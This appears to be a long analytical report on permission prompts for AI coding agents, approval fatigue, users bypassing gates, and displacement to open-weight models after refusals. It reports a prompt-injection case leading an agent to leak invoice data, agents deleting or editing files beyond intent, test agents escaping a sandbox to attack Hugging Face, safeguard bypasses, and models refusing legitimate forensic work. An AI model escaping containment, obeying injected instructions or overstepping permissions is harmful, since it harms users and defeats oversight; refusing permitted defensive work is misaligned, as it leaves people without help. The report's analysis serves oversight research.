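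These results come from a model, and Turan says its main result follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire. The formula uses no human data. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes when fresh and never recovers after a break. Two-thirds of the 125 actions counted as dangerous, a far higher share than a developer would see on an ordinary day.

A rough calculation from Anthropic's figures suggests that asking for approval less often can be safer. If the gate asked about everything and a dangerous request came after 50 others, a person would refuse it about 5 percent of the time. If a filter first removed most of the harmless requests, she would see the dangerous one early and refuse it about 17 percent of the time, provided that the filter passed it on. Filtering is therefore safer for that request if the filter passes on more than 5/17, or about 29 percent, of dangerous requests,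 which even a mediocre filter should do. But this holds only if the number of earlier prompts caused the decline in refusals, and even then the person catches at most 17 percent of the dangerous requests.

Yan's study provides some evidence against the idea that fewer prompts make people more careful. People who decided on all 18 actions approved 40 percent of the unauthorised ones, while those who saw only the 10 that an automated reviewer sent on to them approved 46 percent. People who had written their own rules saw about 11 requests on average and approved 67 percent of the unauthorised actions that reached them. That last figure is somewhat misleading, because anyone who had banned a type of action never saw a request for it, which left the more lenient people to decide. Eighteen requests may also be too few to tire anyone.

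### What the reviewer can see

Fresh reviewers may miss so much partly because the approval prompt leaves out information they need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, found 31 in which the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. One example is a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains, so even a careful reader couldn't tell from the prompt what it would do.

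*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, published in November 2026, tests whether a better screen helps. It covers cases where each step looks acceptable but the combination is dangerous. For example, a user asks an agent to reconcile some invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so the request doesn't show that the file contains the raw rows.

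The experiment assigned 20 volunteers to each of four versions of the approval screen. The first gave a short description of the action, and the second added exact details such as the file and the recipient. The third added the user's original instructions and a complete log of the agent's actions. The fourth combined the facts from the third into a statement of the consequence, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. It did not indicate whether this broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, half of them malicious.

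| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved (%) | Safe requests approved (%) | Median decision time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0 | 91.7 | 16.3 |
| Exact details | 43.3 | 90.0 | 23.4 |
| Full log | 32.5 | 87.5 | 38.6 |
| Stated consequence | 24.2 | 85.8 | 33.2 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The added benefit of stating the consequence is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, volunteers with the fourth screen approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests than those with the full log, but the 95 percent interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, which includes no effect. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers made 7 unsafe approvals out of 30 with each screen. The researchers did not register their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory.

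The better screens also had drawbacks. People took about twice as long over each decision with the fourth screen as with the first, and they refused more safe requests. These drawbacks matter little when half of requests are malicious but a great deal when almost none are.

If the same rates held for the 10,000 requests with 10 dangerous ones, which is a generous assumption, replacing the first screen with the fourth would stop about three more dangerous actions. People would also refuse about 580 more harmless requests and spend roughly 47 more hours deciding, or about 15 hours for each extra dangerous action stopped. That is worth the time if the action would have wiped a company's production database, but not if it would have overwritten a scratch file. If an earlier filter could narrow the 10,000 requests to 100 that still included the 10 dangerous ones, the extra time spent deciding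 would be less than half an hour.

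## How users loosen the gate without leaving the product

A developer who is tired of approving commands can usually set her current agent to stop asking, so she doesn't need to switch to another company's. She can write a standing permission for a type of command, choose not to be asked again when a prompt appears, or turn the checks off for a whole session. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) reviewed 21 agent products in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent works. They also found that "always allow" clicks only widen what an agent may do, and that no product offers a principled way to narrow it again.

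With one click, a user can approve much more than they intend. In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a user asked Codex to replace one word in one file. The approval prompt showed a dense script and included an option to stop being asked about the editing command inside it. Accepting that option also approves later edits to other files, although the user was probably thinking only about the one word.

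### How common bypass is

In August 2026 Anthropic published figures on how Claude Code users had changed their settings. As of June, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a standing permission for shell commands, typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. Sixty-two percent had at some point either turned off approval checks or chosen not to be asked again about shell commands. Twenty-five percent of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

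These figures describe what people did, so they don't depend on anyone's memory or honesty. But Anthropic published them to promote its automated reviewer, and it doesn't say how many users they cover. All three figures also need careful interpretation.

Many of the standing permissions are very broad. Anthropic reports 5 percent for permissions that allow any shell command and another 43 percent for those that allow anything run through a general-purpose programming language, which is nearly the same in practice. If those are shares of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a permission wrote one that allows practically everything. If they are shares of the people who wrote one, about 24 percent of active users have a permission that broad. Anthropic's wording fits the first interpretation better but doesn't settle which is right. Anthropic also reports that the share is growing by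 about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

The 62 percent figure combines small exceptions, such as a developer asking not to be prompted again about running her own tests, with turning off every check. Anthropic doesn't report how many people did each.

The 25 percent figure counts sessions, so heavy users affect it more. Suppose 10 of 100 users each run 30 sessions a week with the checks off, and the other 90 each run 10 with the checks on. Then 300 of 1,200 sessions, or 25 percent, start with the checks off, although only a tenth of users work that way.

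All three figures predate the change of default in August. While the automated reviewer is on, Claude Code ignores standing permissions broad enough to let any program run. Those permissions apply again when the user switches to another mode, so this is only a partial exception to the one-way widening of permissions that Wang and colleagues describe.

### Earned trust or worn-down attention

Anthropic has offered two explanations for why people loosen a gate. They may have learned that the agent is reliable, or they may have grown tired of the approval prompts.

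In its February study of agent autonomy, Anthropic looked at all interactive Claude Code use by people who had signed up after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions the share was over 40 percent. Interruptions rose too, from 5 percent of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9 percent among more experienced users. (A turn is one stretch of the agent's work, from when it starts until it stops.)

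Anthropic interpreted this as users shifting from approving actions to interrupting them, and it describes the gradual rise in automatic approval as trust building steadily. Usage among its own staff fits this account. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

The experienced users in this study were unusual, however. Even someone who signed up on the first eligible day and reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published on 18 February averaged about five sessions a day, weekends included. Such heavy users may have turned the prompts off in their first week. If so, the share of automatic approval would rise with experience even though no user had become more trusting. Anthropic would have to follow the same users over time to rule this out, and it doesn't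 report having done so.

The rise in interruptions doesn't by itself show that users are monitoring agents carefully. Anthropic reports it separately from the rise in automatic approval, so the users who interrupt more may not be the ones who have turned on automatic approval. Users who turn off approval prompts have to interrupt the agent to stop a step they would otherwise have refused, so some of the added interruptions may only replace refusals. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

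People interrupt agents mainly for reasons other than preventing damage. The most common reason, at 32 percent of interruptions, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17 percent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of the corrections may have stopped something dangerous, but Anthropic's list of common reasons has no separate entry for that.

In August Anthropic gave the other explanation, describing the standing permissions as "the same pattern" as users clicking through prompts by reflex. In February it had cited users loosening the gate to argue that regulators shouldn't require approval of every action. In August it cited similar behaviour to argue that its automated reviewer should replace manual approval. Both conclusions suited Anthropic, which sells agents. Both explanations could be right, for different users or for the same user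 on different days, and a settings file doesn't show why a user changed it.

Salerno and colleagues asked people directly. Besides their 18 interviews, they surveyed 115 practitioners and found evidence for both explanations:

- On the side of trust, 57 percent said they were more likely to grant permission to a tool or vendor they trusted, and 32 percent said they paid less attention once an agent had proved reliable.
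- On the side of fatigue, 34 percent had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 21 percent approved requests by default. One interviewee, who sometimes goes straight to bypassing the prompts, complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster.

Another interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after many similar requests. This may have been fatigue or a reasonable inference from experience, but the inference would hold only for requests of the same kind. After a hundred uneventful test runs, a developer has good evidence about the next test run but very little about what the agent will do when it first touches a production database.

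The survey has its own weaknesses. Salerno and colleagues recruited through professional contacts, social media and word of mouth, and just over half of the respondents worked in Sweden or Brazil. They asked the permission questions only of people who had noticed an agent asking for permission or weren't sure whether they had, which excluded 8 of the 115 respondents. Some of those eight may not have noticed any requests because they had always worked with the checks off.

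A smaller study points more strongly to fatigue. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "always allow" just to make prompts go away, and only 3 read the prompts carefully. But 14 said they would let a model decide what to approve only when little was at stake. At least 11 people must have given both answers, so they distrusted an automated reviewer while no longer really reviewing anything themselves. The researchers recruited through departmental mailing lists and LinkedIn, and the sample is too small for the exact proportions to be reliable.

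People also seem to want more prompts when they plan than when they work. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, participants without professional software backgrounds could decide in advance what an agent was allowed to do. Salerno and colleagues point out that they set most of their rules to "ask", which put the decision off until the agent acted. If people loosened their rules out of a considered preference, we might expect them to choose looser rules when they have time to think. But these participants had never supervised the agent, so they had no reason yet to trust it, and choosing "ask" in an experiment is little trouble.

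What people do after a bad experience could help separate the explanations. Someone who loosened the gate out of trust should tighten it when the agent destroys her work, whereas someone who was worn out may leave it alone. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who had heard of security problems with agents were more likely than others to approve actions without close review, which is tentative evidence against the trust explanation. But one of Salerno's interviewees became more cautious after reading horror stories about agents. Anthropic has the settings data and could check how often users turn prompts back on after an incident.

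### Why people skip security steps

Researchers studied this behaviour long before AI agents. In *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) asked 17 employees of two large companies why they did or didn't follow security rules. They found that people weigh a rule's personal burden against its benefit to them. The "budget" is the limited effort employees will put into security before they start skipping steps.

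According to *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a set of slides that summarises the idea, the burden an employee perceives matters more than the measurable burden, and it accumulates across tasks. An approval prompt may take ten seconds to answer every time, but the fortieth may feel much more burdensome than the first. Passwords and software updates add to the same burden. Even a correctly answered prompt about a harmless command can therefore do some damage, because it uses up effort the user might have spent on a careful code review.

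An exhausted budget makes a reviewer less willing to concentrate, whereas approval fatigue makes her less able to. Even an alert developer may decide that reading prompts isn't worth her time and turn them off. The theory is plausible, but 17 interviews are better suited to suggesting an explanation than to testing one.

Herley (2009) went further in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, arguing that ignoring security advice is often rational. He considers advice worth following across a whole population only if the effort it demands from everyone is smaller than the losses it prevents. Everyone has to make that effort every day, although most people never become victims.

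Herley supposes that an attack hits 1 percent of users each year and that each victim loses 10 hours. Averaged over all users, that is 10/(365 × 100) hours, or about one second per user per day. Advice that takes users longer than that each day wastes more time than the attack does, even if it works perfectly. Herley also looked at real losses, such as PayPal's total fraud in 2008, which came to about 13 cents per active user, or roughly a minute's work at the minimum wage.

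We can apply the same test to the hypothetical session with 40 requests, which took the developer 400 seconds to handle. Suppose that a dangerous action would cost her 10 hours of repairs and that she would stop 13.6 percent of such actions, as Anthropic's testers did. Let *p* be the chance that a dangerous action comes up in a session. Handling the prompts saves her time only if

*p* × 0.136 × 36,000 seconds > 400 seconds,

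which means that a dangerous action would have to come up in more than about one session in 12. If it would cost 1,000 hours, as the loss of a company database might, one session in about 1,200 would be enough.

The frequency of dangerous actions in ordinary work is uncertain. Anthropic reports that at the payroll company Gusto, the automated reviewer blocked something in about 10 percent of sessions. That is close to one in 12, but the blocked actions presumably included false alarms and minor problems, and few would have caused anyone to lose 10 hours. So a developer who turns the prompts off for routine work on code she can restore may well be making a sensible choice. The calculation does not support turning them off near a production database.

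Prompts can also fail Herley's test by offering no protection. He points out that effort is pointless when the advice can't prevent the harm. For example, a strong password doesn't help someone whose computer records every keystroke for a thief. Similarly, a prompt like the one for `python3 setup.py` doesn't show what the command will do, so a user loses no protection by not reading it closely.

But Herley's argument explains the behaviour better than it justifies it. The users he describes could ignore advice partly because banks repaid most of their losses. A developer whose agent leaks customer records is in a similar position, since much of the harm falls on the customers. Turning the prompts off may be reasonable for her and still bad for everyone else. Salerno's survey provides a little evidence that people don't simply exploit this. In it, 31 percent said they were more careful at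 work than on personal projects, although at work most of the damage would fall on somebody else. They may be conscientious or worried about their jobs.

Herley's users also faced losses that were modest and roughly known. A developer has to judge a small chance of a very large loss, with hardly any data on how likely or how large it is. She may have left approval prompts off because she judged the risk correctly, or only because nothing has gone wrong so far.

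### What happens when nobody is asked

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* contains the fullest collection of cases in which something went wrong. Its 290 public reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and involve 13 products, with Claude Code and Codex accounting for more than half of the reports. Most (205) came from GitHub issue trackers, where users report software faults, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. The researchers counted automatic approval by the user as one of the causes in 80 of the reports.

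That is 28 percent of the reports, which looks close to the 25 percent of Claude Code sessions that start with the checks off. Comparing the two figures doesn't reveal how much turning the checks off raises the risk, because the reports cover other products and earlier years, and 83 of them describe weaknesses that nobody had shown to cause harm. People also choose what to report, so the reports show how damage happens but can't be used to calculate how often. A user who lost her files after turning off the safeguards may be too embarrassed to file a complaint, or angry enough to post about it widely.

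Where the researchers could tell whether the user recovered, 40 percent of cases involved some permanent loss, and only 31 percent were easy to fix. Yet in 83 percent of the cases where they knew when the user found out, the user noticed at once. This casts doubt on the idea that experienced users can safely replace approval with interruption, because a developer who sees a deletion as it happens may still be too late to stop it. The figures probably exaggerate the problem, since people have more reason to report permanent losses than files they restored in a minute. The researchers also don't give separate figures for the 80 cases with automatic approval.

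One Cursor user turned off deletion protection so that the agent could remove some duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90 percent of the project. The user had a good reason to loosen the gate for the first task, but the setting stayed loose after that reason no longer applied. A prompt that interrupts too often at least lets the user decide each time. A standing permission takes effort to remove, and the user has no reason to think about it until it causes trouble.

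Loosening a gate can also cause smaller annoyances that never get reported as bugs. One of Salerno's interviewees asked an agent to change one project but gave it access to the whole workspace, and the agent changed other projects too. Another found that an agent with full permission sometimes created extra files and edited the project's documentation without being asked. Both agents stayed within their permissions but did more than the user wanted.

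### Bypass with other protection in place

People who turn off prompts don't always give up on safety. Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, analysed 118 interviews with employees of a large multinational company. They found employees who considered the official rule unworkable and devised protections of their own. They called this shadow security, a third response besides the compliance and non-compliance that earlier research had assumed were the only two.

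Many developers seem to relax approval requirements when other safeguards limit the damage an agent can do. In Salerno's survey, 82 percent of respondents were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and half set limits on the agent before it started. Some interviewees gave blanket approval but kept passwords and sensitive code out of the agent's reach. A developer who turns off the checks inside a disposable copy of her project may be safer than one who clicks through 40 prompts on a laptop that holds her company's credentials. Anthropic's 25 percent figure includes sessions with these other safeguards, so it overstates how many ran without protection.

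Safeguards that developers set up themselves can fail. Even in an isolated environment, the agent can delete or leak whatever the developer has put there. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* also describes isolation that blocked legitimate work such as running tests. The product then repeatedly prompted users for permission to run commands outside the isolated environment, which pushed them to turn the isolation off as well.

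Developers at a company may not be able to change the setting themselves. Administrators can set a default mode for everyone who uses Claude Code, as the healthcare company Garner Health did for all 550 of its employees. If an employer instead requires manual approval of every action and prevents staff from changing that, a developer who wants to leave an agent running overnight has three options. She can accept the rule, use a personal account, or use an agent her employer hasn't approved. In either of the last two cases, the employer's code passes through a tool whose settings and logs the employer can't see.

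Shadow security makes this response plausible, but the interviews took place in one company before AI agents existed, and they can't show how many developers would go that far. Neither Anthropic nor Salerno and colleagues report how often it happens. In a submission to the REF, the UK's national assessment of university research, University College London describes such workarounds as a chance for organisations to learn which rules their staff can't tolerate. Gusto seems to have taken that view. Its engineers were so tired of permission prompts that they were moving towards bypassing the checks entirely, so the company adopted the automated reviewer.

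## When users move to another provider or an open-weight model

Gusto's engineers could avoid permission prompts by changing a setting in Claude Code. A user whose agent refuses a task has no such setting, but she can give up on the task, try to persuade the model, or take the work to a different model.

For a gate to cause displacement, it has to block or delay something the user needs. Another model has to do the work well enough, and moving has to cost her less than staying. We can put this roughly as an inequality. Let *b* be the time the gate costs her per session, *q* the extra time she would lose per session by using a worse agent, *S* the one-off time it takes to move, and *n* the number of sessions she expects to run. Moving saves her time if

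*n* × (*b* − *q*) > *S*.

In the session with 40 approval requests, *b* is 400 seconds if we count only handling time. Suppose she spends 10 hours installing another agent and learning to use it. If the new agent is just as good, she recovers that time after 90 sessions. If she loses an extra five minutes per session to its mistakes, she needs 360. But she can usually bring *b* close to zero by loosening the approval requirements on her current agent, and then switching would never save her time overall.

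After a refusal, *b* is what the user loses by doing the task without that model or not doing it at all. This loss can exceed *S* on the first refusal.

The alternative also has to be good enough, and for agents this was still an obstacle in mid-2026. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of agents' work, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 83.4 percent and the best open-weight model scored 67.9 percent (Carey, *Mozilla Report*), so the open-weight model failed about twice as often. Both sides have released stronger models since. A developer who wants fewer interruptions would gain little from an agent that fails twice as often, but someone whose model has refused the job may be happy with the weaker agent.

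### Hugging Face and the refused attack logs

The clearest case of displacement followed an attack on Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. From 9 to 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the company's systems, leaving a log of more than 17,000 actions. Hugging Face's staff needed to reconstruct the sequence of events, list the passwords and keys the agents had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. The log was too long to work through by hand, so they wanted AI models to read it.

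Hugging Face's investigators started with commercial models. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, explains that the work required submitting large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code, which the providers' safeguards blocked because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The company didn't name the models at first, but its later technical report identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had refused much of the work, according to Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* adds that the safeguards treated taking an exploit apart the same as launching one.

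The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI), on Hugging Face's own machines. Hugging Face reports that its AI-driven analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

All the conditions for displacement were met here: the refusals blocked urgent work, GLM-5.2 had come out about a month earlier and could do the job, and Hugging Face already had the hardware and engineers to run it. Many victims of an attack would not have those resources. Anthropic passes blocked Fable 5 requests to Opus 4.8 as a fallback, but that is little help to a customer whose work Opus refuses too.

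Hugging Face seems to have switched to an open-weight model because the commercial models refused its requests. Running the model in-house also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials from leaving the company, which Hugging Face counts as a second benefit. But privacy alone had not been enough to make it start with an open-weight model, since it tried the commercial ones first.

Approval prompts would hardly have had the same effect, since the staff could have said yes and carried on.

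Hugging Face moved only one task, and there is no sign that it changed supplier for its other work. It wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The broadcaster CNA reported that by 21 July OpenAI had admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives verified defenders wider access, so the company had a commercial option again within days.

The effect could still outlast the incident. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and have it ready before an attack. A team that follows this advice incurs most of *S* in advance. The next time it has an attack log to read, it may use the open-weight model without checking whether a commercial one would help.

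Clement Delangue, one of Hugging Face's founders, argued after the attack that defenders everywhere need more powerful models without restrictions, "especially open ones". Open-weight models are central to Hugging Face's business, but people with less at stake describe the same problem. In SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says he still uses Claude Opus 4.6 for security work because the safeguards on newer models increasingly block legitimate analysis of exploit code.

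Krell's choice is a mild form of displacement. Work that might have gone to a newer Claude model stays on an older one, and Anthropic keeps the customer. If Anthropic withdraws Opus 4.6, he will have to choose again and may take the work to a rival.

Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that some providers offer special access to researchers who work on defence, but that those who study offensive capabilities find it much harder to get. She sees open models as another option for them.

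These are all security specialists, whose ordinary work can trigger filters meant to stop attacks. We shouldn't assume that refusals drive away accountants or web designers at a similar rate. Anthropic acknowledged that the filter it added to Fable 5 in July flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, so ordinary developers get some refusals too, but the automatic switch to Opus 4.8 will often be good enough for them.

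### Nearly three weeks without Fable 5

A month before the attack on Hugging Face, a US government order led Anthropic to make Fable 5 unavailable to everyone. Anthropic had released the model on 9 June 2026. On the evening of 12 June, the government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality on the spot, so it shut down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that only selected security partners could use. Its other models stayed available (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July.

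The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. In the one case where Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a vulnerability, every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had a strong incentive to play down the danger of its own model, but if it is right, anyone who wanted Fable 5 for that purpose already had a good enough alternative.

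Journalists soon reported that users were turning to open-weight models. eNCA's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*, a report from the news agency AFP, quotes Haitham Mengad, co-founder of a music start-up, who called the episode "a powerful moment" for seeing open models as an alternative. It also cites figures from OpenRouter, a platform that passes requests to many models, where the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55 percent in January to 33 percent in June.

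The suspension began only in mid-June, so it can't explain most of that fall. Fortune (2026) reported that the four most-used models on OpenRouter in the week of the order were already Chinese. AFP itself notes that open models had been winning users before the order because closed ones kept getting more expensive. Z.ai also released GLM-5.2 to software developers on 16 June, four days after the order, at about a fifth of the price of Opus 4.8. Some of the people who tried it would have done so regardless of what happened to Fable 5.

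Vercel, which runs a similar service called AI Gateway, has better data. Its *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that Fable 5 was already receiving 22 requests for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8 when the suspension began. After the model returned, its daily volume went back almost exactly to the earlier level. But Vercel concludes that the customers were different, because nine in ten of the teams that used the model in July had not used it before (*DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%*, 2026).

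That conclusion doesn't follow from the nine-in-ten figure. Suppose 100 teams used Fable 5 in its first four days, and all of them returned in July along with 900 teams that had never tried it. Nine in ten of July's teams would be new, although nobody had left. If only 100 teams used it in July, then at least 90 of the original 100 did not return. Vercel gives no team counts, so we can't tell which case is closer to the truth. We would expect many newcomers anyway, because Fable 5 was available for only four days in June but for all of July.

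We also don't know where any lost teams went. They could have moved to Opus 4.8, which was available throughout, and remained Anthropic's customers. Anthropic's share of spending on the gateway was about 61 percent in April, before Fable 5 existed, then 65 percent in May, 61 percent in June and 65 percent in July. Since the share had been as low in April, the June drop may not mean that teams left Anthropic because of Fable 5.

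The suspension probably pushed companies more toward adding a second supplier than toward leaving the first. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable model is back*, argues that customers learned not to rely on American frontier models for anything essential without a fallback. Oren Michels, who runs the software company Barndoor AI, told AFP that large companies no longer buy from only one AI provider.

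But the customers who drew this lesson were reacting to a product vanishing overnight, which approval prompts don't cause. Removing every prompt would not reassure a customer who fears another government order.

### Why open-weight models are gaining users

Use of open-weight models has risen, and critics of approval requirements sometimes cite this as a sign that people are fleeing restrictions. In July 2026 Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser and an advocate of open-source software, reported that open models accounted for roughly a third of AI use but only 4 percent of revenue. Its usage analysis draws on OpenRouter data. Hall, citing Mozilla, reports that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August were Chinese and open-weight.

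Vercel's two reports show similar results and allow a comparison over time. They measure volume in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write.

| Share of AI Gateway (%) | April 2026 | June 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, tokens | 11 | 29 | 36 |
| Open-weight models, spending | under 4 | under 4 | 8.6 |
| DeepSeek, tokens | under 1 | 22.6 | about 25 |
| Google, tokens | almost 40 | 24 | 10.7 |
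| Anthropic, spending | over 60 | 61 | 65.1 |

The growth seems to have continued. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports a record share of 62 percent of the gateway's tokens on 22 August. That figure may not be directly comparable with Vercel's monthly figures, because it covers a single day and Vercel's count only four Chinese labs that serve their own models.

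Open-weight models can gain share without people leaving closed models. The gateway's total volume grew by 59 percent in July. If June's volume was 100 units, open-weight models went from 29 units to about 57, and everything else went from 71 to about 102. Much of the new volume may be work that people hadn't previously given to any model.

OpenRouter and Vercel are also unusual places to measure loyalty because they are designed to make switching models easy. On Vercel's gateway, a customer switches by changing one line of code. The figures exclude developers who subscribe to a single coding agent, unless they also send requests through one of the platforms.

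Price explains much of the pattern. Open-weight models on Vercel's gateway cost about a seventh as much per token as the leading American labs' models. Most of their volume came from DeepSeek, which grew by taking over cheap, high-volume work. Google lost by far the most, and Vercel traces Google's losses mainly to consumer products such as personal assistants. Anthropic's share of spending rose, even though its newest model had just been unavailable for nearly three weeks and had returned with a stricter filter. If restrictions had been driving the change, we might expect Anthropic to have lost the most.

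This argument is incomplete because refusals could lead a company to move a small but important part of its work without changing the totals much. Vercel found that GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, a newer Moonshot model, were the first open-weight models to win a meaningful share of the demanding work that closed models used to do. Both cost far more than DeepSeek, but GLM-5.2 was still much cheaper than Opus, so their buyers may have been saving money. They could also have had other motives.

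Developers in the survey behind Mozilla's report gave cost and privacy as their top reasons for choosing models. But privacy can explain only a little of the growth on Vercel's gateway, because the customers in Vercel's figures were sending their requests to the labs' own services. They didn't get the data protection that a company gets from running an open-weight model on its own machines, as Hugging Face did.

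These figures leave out the clearest case of displacement. Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 in-house, so its use did not pass through any gateway. If people who leave over refusals mostly run models themselves, the usage data could miss almost all of them.

There is good evidence that low prices moved a lot of use, survey evidence that privacy matters, and some testimony that customers worried about availability after June. For refusals, there are a few well-described cases but no figure for the share of use they displaced. Approval prompts barely come up in these sources. Mozilla notes in its summary that users approve agents' requests by default, but it treats this as a weakness in agent software, not as a reason for choosing open models. None of the customers AFP quotes complains about having to approve things.

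### Changing the model does not remove the prompts

The growth of open-weight models is weak evidence about approval prompts because the scaffold, not the model, enforces them, as we saw with Claude Code. A developer who moves from Claude to GLM-5.2 but keeps a scaffold that requires approval for every command will get just as many prompts, and possibly more if the new model needs more attempts. She has to change the scaffold or its settings to avoid them.

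Some open scaffolds require fewer approvals. OpenClaw is open-source agent software that people can run on their own computers. Its documentation, *Exec approvals*, describes two settings for commands on the user's machine. One determines which commands the agent may run, and it allows all of them by default. The other determines when the agent has to ask, and it is "off" by default. The agent therefore runs ordinary commands without approval unless the user changes the settings. If commands run in a sandbox, the default is to deny them.

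OpenClaw users who want more protection can choose a "cautious" preset, which lets the agent run commands from an approved list and has it ask the user about everything else. They can also have an automated reviewer check commands that aren't on the list. OpenClaw offers much the same range of checks as Claude Code, but its default settings are very different.

Open software can have strict defaults. KiloClaw uses OpenClaw's approval system but with the opposite default, blocking every command on the user's machine until the user lists the ones to allow, according to Kilo's *Exec Approvals*.

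A user can get OpenClaw's defaults while still using Anthropic's models, because OpenClaw can run Claude Code underneath. OpenClaw's own policy then decides which commands need approval. Someone who moves to OpenClaw because she is tired of prompts may therefore lose action approval but keep paying Anthropic for a model that refuses the same requests as before. Someone who puts an open-weight model into a strict scaffold keeps action approval but loses the restrictions that come with Anthropic's models.

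OpenClaw's popularity doesn't establish that users want to avoid approvals. They might equally choose it because it is free, because they can change its code, or because they can connect it to whichever model they like. Many probably don't know what the default is until they notice that the agent hasn't asked them to approve anything. To learn whether the default attracts users, researchers would have to ask new users why they chose OpenClaw, or compare uptake of otherwise similar products with different defaults.

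### What it costs to switch

Companies that have replaced the model in a working product say switching is harder than Vercel's one-line change makes it look. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October survey by the news site VentureBeat of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Of all respondents, 47 percent said their company had replaced the model in a production system in the past year while keeping the surrounding application.

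Among those whose companies had done so:

- 70 percent said it took a few weeks or more of engineering work beyond the change of model.
- 36 percent said it took more than a month.
- 13 percent said it took almost no effort.
- 45 percent said performance dropped and they had to rework the application, or that they went back to the old model.

Engineers write instructions, tools and tests around how one model behaves, and another model may respond to them differently. Ben Kus, the chief technology officer of the file-storage company Box, told Marshall that a new model sometimes "just maybe acts differently". PayPal found that when it trained a model further on its own examples, it had to repeat the training for the next model, and it now relies on such training less.

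The survey probably understates how hard it is to switch, because it measures the work only for companies that went ahead, and those that expected the most trouble may have decided against it. Still, nearly half of the respondents' companies had switched within a year, so weeks of work evidently don't stop a company with a strong enough reason. VentureBeat didn't ask why they switched.

How hard it is to switch also depends heavily on what the user is moving. Hugging Face had a set of logs to analyse once, with no customers relying on the result and no old application to rebuild. Vercel found that among teams with substantial use in both June and July, three in five shifted at least a quarter of their use between models. Much of that may have been new work, or separate tasks that a team could give to a different model without changing a finished product. Sudhanshu Bist of the freelance marketplace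 Upwork makes a similar distinction. He would happily let a smaller model finish a coding challenge that a larger one had started, but would probably keep the existing model in a production system.

Chinese models carry further risks that engineering can't remove. Kahn points out that a Western company can keep its data in-house by running such a model itself, but that it still risks its reputation, and that the US government might later forbid American companies to use the model. A company that has just seen a government order remove Fable 5 has reason to take the risk of a ban seriously.

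The difficulty of switching does more to keep customers who object to refusals than customers who object to approval prompts. A company that builds its own application on a provider's model normally writes or chooses the scaffold, so it decides what needs approval. The refusals come with the model, and avoiding them can mean switching models, with those weeks of work. But a developer who uses a ready-made agent such as Claude Code has no application to rebuild and might be able to try a rival within an afternoon. VentureBeat's figures therefore overstate how hard it would be for her to leave.

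But she also has less to gain from switching. Most of the products that Wang and colleagues reviewed ask for approval, so a rival product may well do the same. If her employer has locked the setting, she has more reason to switch, but she usually can't choose a new provider for the whole company.

None of these surveys and usage records isolates how many users switch because they have to approve an agent's actions. Vercel can see which model handled a request, but its reports don't cover whether a person had to approve the agent's next action. VentureBeat asked about swaps but not the reasons for them. The people who say a restriction made them leave or hold back are describing refusals rather than approval requirements.

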